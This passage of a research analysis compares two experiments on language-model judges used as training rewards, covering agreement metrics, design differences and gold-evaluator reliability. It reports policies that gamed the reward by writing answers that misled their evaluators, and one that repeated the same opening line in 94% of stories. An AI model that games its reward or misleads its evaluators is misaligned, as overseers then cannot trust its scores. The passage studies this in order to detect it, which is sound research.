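Agreement on fixed data was a poor guide to usefulness in training here. Three of these judges had an agreement of 85.9 or 86.0, but the gold evaluator gave very different scores to the policies trained with them. The score-only judge that received written criteria had the highest agreement, but the policies trained with it still hacked the reward.

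Reasoning didn't help on its own. The judges trained only with reinforcement learning also wrote out their reasoning, but had never seen the gold evaluator's. Qwen3-4B, prompted to reason but not fine-tuned, brought only limited improvement. The amount of reasoning the judges imitated also mattered; the short, medium and long versions averaged 43, 200 and 982 tokens.

The judges trained only with reinforcement learning are the closest match to correctness-only training, but their reward depended on the distance from the gold evaluator's score, so it carried more information than a 1 or a 0. A plain correctness reward is therefore less likely to have been enough in this setting, though the experiment didn't include one.

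The scores of the highest-rated policies rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. When the researchers read the answers, they found that these policies had reached their high scores by learning to write answers that misled the evaluators.

### Why the two experiments disagree

The reasoning judges usually lost to the verdict-only judges in one experiment and clearly beat the score-only judges in the other. The designs differ in many ways:

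| | Raychev and colleagues | Liu, Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Creative writing | General instructions |
| Judge's output | A or B | Mostly a score from 0 to 9 |
| Gold evaluator | 32B Qwen3 model that gives only a verdict | gpt-oss-120b, with long reasoning |
| Source of its preferences | Reddit votes | The model's own assessments |
| Training of the reasoning judges | GRPO on correct verdicts | Imitation of the gold evaluator's reasoning, then GRPO |
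| Policy training | Online DPO, about 460 steps | GRPO, up to 1,200 steps |

The difference between pairs and scores probably isn't the main cause. Liu, Yu and colleagues repeated their experiment with judges that compare two answers, and the gold evaluator again preferred the policy trained with the reasoning judge. That judge also had higher static accuracy (94.8% versus 90.0%). They ran this test on a smaller scale because comparing every pair of answers in a group made training take about six times as long.

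A general advantage or disadvantage of written reasoning can't explain both results either. Reasoning judges without access to the gold evaluator's reasoning did poorly in both experiments.

The data aren't enough to separate the effects of the remaining differences. Creative writing may gain less from reasoning than general instructions do. A judge's errors may also affect online DPO and GRPO differently, since DPO uses only the winner of each pair, while GRPO with scores also uses the size of the difference. Training length could also matter, because a run of 460 steps would have ended before the late rise that Liu, Yu and colleagues saw, although steps in the two experiments involve different amounts of data.

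Both results could be explained by how fully the judges imitated the gold evaluator. In each experiment, the more successful judges had learned to reproduce everything it wrote. The Reddit-trained evaluator wrote only a letter, as did the verdict-only judges, while the reasoning judges had to invent rationales that the evaluator never used. In the other experiment, gpt-oss-120b wrote reasoning and a score. The best judges reproduced both, while the score-only judges reproduced only the score. If two judges agree with the gold evaluator equally often on familiar answers, the one that reaches its verdicts in the same way as the evaluator may agree with it more often on unfamiliar ones.

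Raychev and colleagues raise the related possibility that their trained judges fall back on the preferences of the original Qwen3 models when stories are unfamiliar. The gold evaluator and the verdict-only judges may fall back on the same preferences because both are Qwen3 models that answer without reasoning. To test this, Raychev and colleagues propose comparing the gold evaluator with its own untrained base model on stories written by people and on stories from early and late in policy training. A more direct test of the broader account would be to train both kinds of judge twice, once with a gold evaluator that reasons and once with the same model giving only verdicts. If the kind of judge that did better depended on the evaluator, the advantage would come from similarity to the evaluator, not from reasoning or its absence.

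### When the gold evaluator is wrong

A gold evaluator makes these experiments practical because it can label thousands of training pairs and rate every version of a policy. It also makes reward hacking measurable. If the judge's reward rises while the gold evaluator's score falls, the policy has learned something that only the judge rewards. But if the judge and the gold evaluator share a weakness, a policy that exploits it gets high scores from both, and the exploit is mistaken for success.

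Copying the gold evaluator more closely makes this more likely. If a judge learns to reason exactly like gpt-oss-120b, it also learns the same mistakes, and a policy trained with that judge is in effect trained against gpt-oss-120b itself. The imitation that prevented one kind of reward hacking in the experiment by Liu, Yu and colleagues may therefore have made another kind easier. They changed the gold evaluator's instructions several times to make it harder to mislead, but this did not work.

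Evaluators from different developers can share weaknesses, so their agreement is limited evidence of quality. The Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena Hard v2, above several much stronger models. GPT-4.1 graded the answers and had no part in training the judge or the policy. The same caution applies to the 7-point gain in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, which comes from the same benchmark. Nothing suggests that the policy in that study misled its evaluator, but human ratings of a sample of its answers would make the gain more convincing.

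Low scores from a gold evaluator are more reliable than high ones. Training rewards a policy for answers its judge scores highly, including answers that exploit the judge's mistakes. If the gold evaluator, a stronger model, then rejects one of these answers, the answer probably has a real fault, but an answer it accepts may be good or may exploit a mistake that both models make. The low scores of policies trained with score-only judges are therefore good evidence of reward hacking, but the high scores of policies trained with reasoning judges are not evidence of good answers.

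Raychev and colleagues checked the story experiment's gold evaluator against a different model, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3. Qwen3 compared stories from the policies at their peaks, on 40 prompts for each judge size. It chose the story from the verdict-only judge's policy in 17 of 40 comparisons with 4-billion-parameter judges and 25 of 40 with 14-billion-parameter judges, or 42 of 80 overall. The researchers call this inconclusive.

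The Elo ratings imply that the verdict-only judge's policy should have won about 69% of the comparisons in the first setting and 82% in the second. It won 42.5% and 62.5%, with 95% intervals whose upper limits were only 58% and 76%. The ratings are also uncertain, and the lower limits of their intervals imply 57% and 68%, so the two evaluators could still agree on a smaller advantage. But part of the lead in the main experiment may reflect the gold evaluator's preferences more than the quality of the stories. The gold evaluator's 79% agreement with Reddit votes doesn't rule this out, because those votes were on stories written by people, not by a policy trained to win.

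The gold evaluator also can't detect repetition across many stories, because it compares only two at a time. When a 4-billion-parameter policy was trained with a verdict-only judge, 94% of the stories from the policy's peak began with the same line. The gold evaluator still rated this policy above the one trained with a reasoning judge. A person who read a dozen of the stories would notice the repeated opening.
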